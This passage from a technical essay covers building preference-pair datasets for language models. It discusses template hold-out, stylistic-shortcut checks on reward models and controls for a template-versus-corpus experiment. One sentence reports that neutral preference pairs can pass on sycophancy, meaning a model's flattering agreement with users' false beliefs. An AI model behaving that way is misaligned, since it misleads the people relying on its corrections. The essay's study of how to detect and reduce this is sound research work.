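All these controls strengthen or weaken whatever the templates teach, including their shortcuts. A model that has learned the wording of the templates will pass a test made of new fillings, so it is better to hold out whole templates. For source A, this means training on 16 templates and testing on the other 4, then rotating until each template has been held out. If the model orders 98% of the pairs correctly with new fillings but only 60% with new templates, it has mostly learned the wordings. The rotation matters because 40 test pairs from 4 templates give only about as much information as 5 independent pairs, at the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier.

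A held-out template can still share a shortcut with all the others. For instance, every chosen answer in the original source A opens with "No". *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to find such shortcuts. A language model wrote both answers in each of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs. It was instructed to follow a particular user's stated needs in the chosen answer and to avoid them in the rejected one. These different instructions might also have made the answers differ in style, so Ma and colleagues made three checks.

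The first check was word overlap within pairs, which was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen answers also shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the user's needs as the rejected answers did. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because two answers can share most of their words and still differ in a telltale opening.

Ma and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected answers by style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements, including the number of tokens, average sentence length and density of punctuation. Each user's data went entirely into either the training set or the test set, and anyone writing template pairs should split them by template in the same way. The classifiers were right 61 to 65% of the time.

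Ma and colleagues' conclusion that style gives no reliable way to separate the answers seems too strong, because their classifiers reached 65% accuracy and guessing would give 50%. If the classifiers judged one answer at a time, a normal model implies that their accuracy would rise to about 71% when comparing two answers side by side. Several of the reward models they tested scored below 70%. A weak stylistic signal remains, although this doesn't prove that any reward model uses it.

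The third check tested whether six reward models relied on particular phrases. A language model paraphrased every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It should have fallen further if they had relied on particular phrases.

For source A, a classifier given only the first word of each response would reveal the "No" shortcut before training. After training, the author can paraphrase the prompts, for example by changing "I read that lightning never strikes the same place twice. That's right, isn't it?" to "someone at work said lightning can't hit the same spot twice, guess that makes sense". If the model then corrected the user much less often, that would mean the behaviour depends on the template. Prompts in which the user is right test whether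 the model also "corrects" true claims.

The last step is to generate complete replies with the model and read them, because the replies can stay unchanged even when the margin is good, as in the Manacá DPO attempts. Reading fifty replies to each kind of prompt would reveal most large problems, including a fixed phrase that appears in every correction.

### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published an experiment yet that trains the same model on hand-written template pairs and on filtered corpus pairs and compares the results, though a few studies come close.

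D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the same prompts and number of training steps for all four of their datasets. Small revisions gave the best results on MixEval-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, however, judged pairs of the model's own answers raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.6 points, while the revisions raised it by 5.1 points, using the best objective from the same family for each dataset. The best dataset therefore depended on the test and the objective, and none of the datasets contained templates.

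*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared natural rejected answers (real reviews by other people) with constructed ones (reviews by a language model) for a model that imitates a person's book reviews. With DPO, the natural answers worked better on all three measures of overlap with the person's own review. With another method, CoPE, the constructed answers worked better on two of the three. The complementary sources in *Olmo 3* were judged pairs and pairs made by a rule about model size, not template pairs.

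A direct experiment on the running example would need at least the first four of these training sets. The last column is based on 250 batches of 32 pairs for every set, so that all models get the same number of updates.

| Training set | Distinct pairs | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 200 | 40 |
| Random subset of the corpus | 200 | 40 |
| Corpus only | 6,000 | 1.3 |
| Corpus and templates | 6,200 | 1 over the corpus, 10 over the templates |
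| Corpus with 200 of its own pairs repeated | 6,000 | 1 over the corpus, 10 extra over the 200 |

The random subset separates the effect of the pairs' source from the effect of their number. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a similar control, comparing 25,000 selected pairs with 25,000 random ones from the same pool. The fifth set controls for repetition, since the combination repeats some pairs ten times and might look good or bad for that reason alone.

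Forty passes over 200 pairs may be far too many, so the experimenter should save each model at several points, for example after 7, 25, 75 and 250 batches. Each set should also get its own learning rate, because a rate that suits noisy corpus pairs may be too high for sharp template pairs. The experimenter should choose the rate and the stopping point using prompts that are not in the final tests.

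The tests should cover false beliefs in held-out templates, false beliefs in the middle of ordinary requests, true beliefs, and general ability. All of them should also be run on the corpus-only model, because *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that neutral pairs can transmit sycophancy.

Each set needs repeated runs. Suppose runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 2 points because of the random seed. With one run per set, the difference between two sets has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a real advantage of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With five runs per set, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Each run should also use a new random subset of the corpus and, if the author can write enough templates, a different selection of them. Otherwise the result might apply only to the 20 templates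 used.
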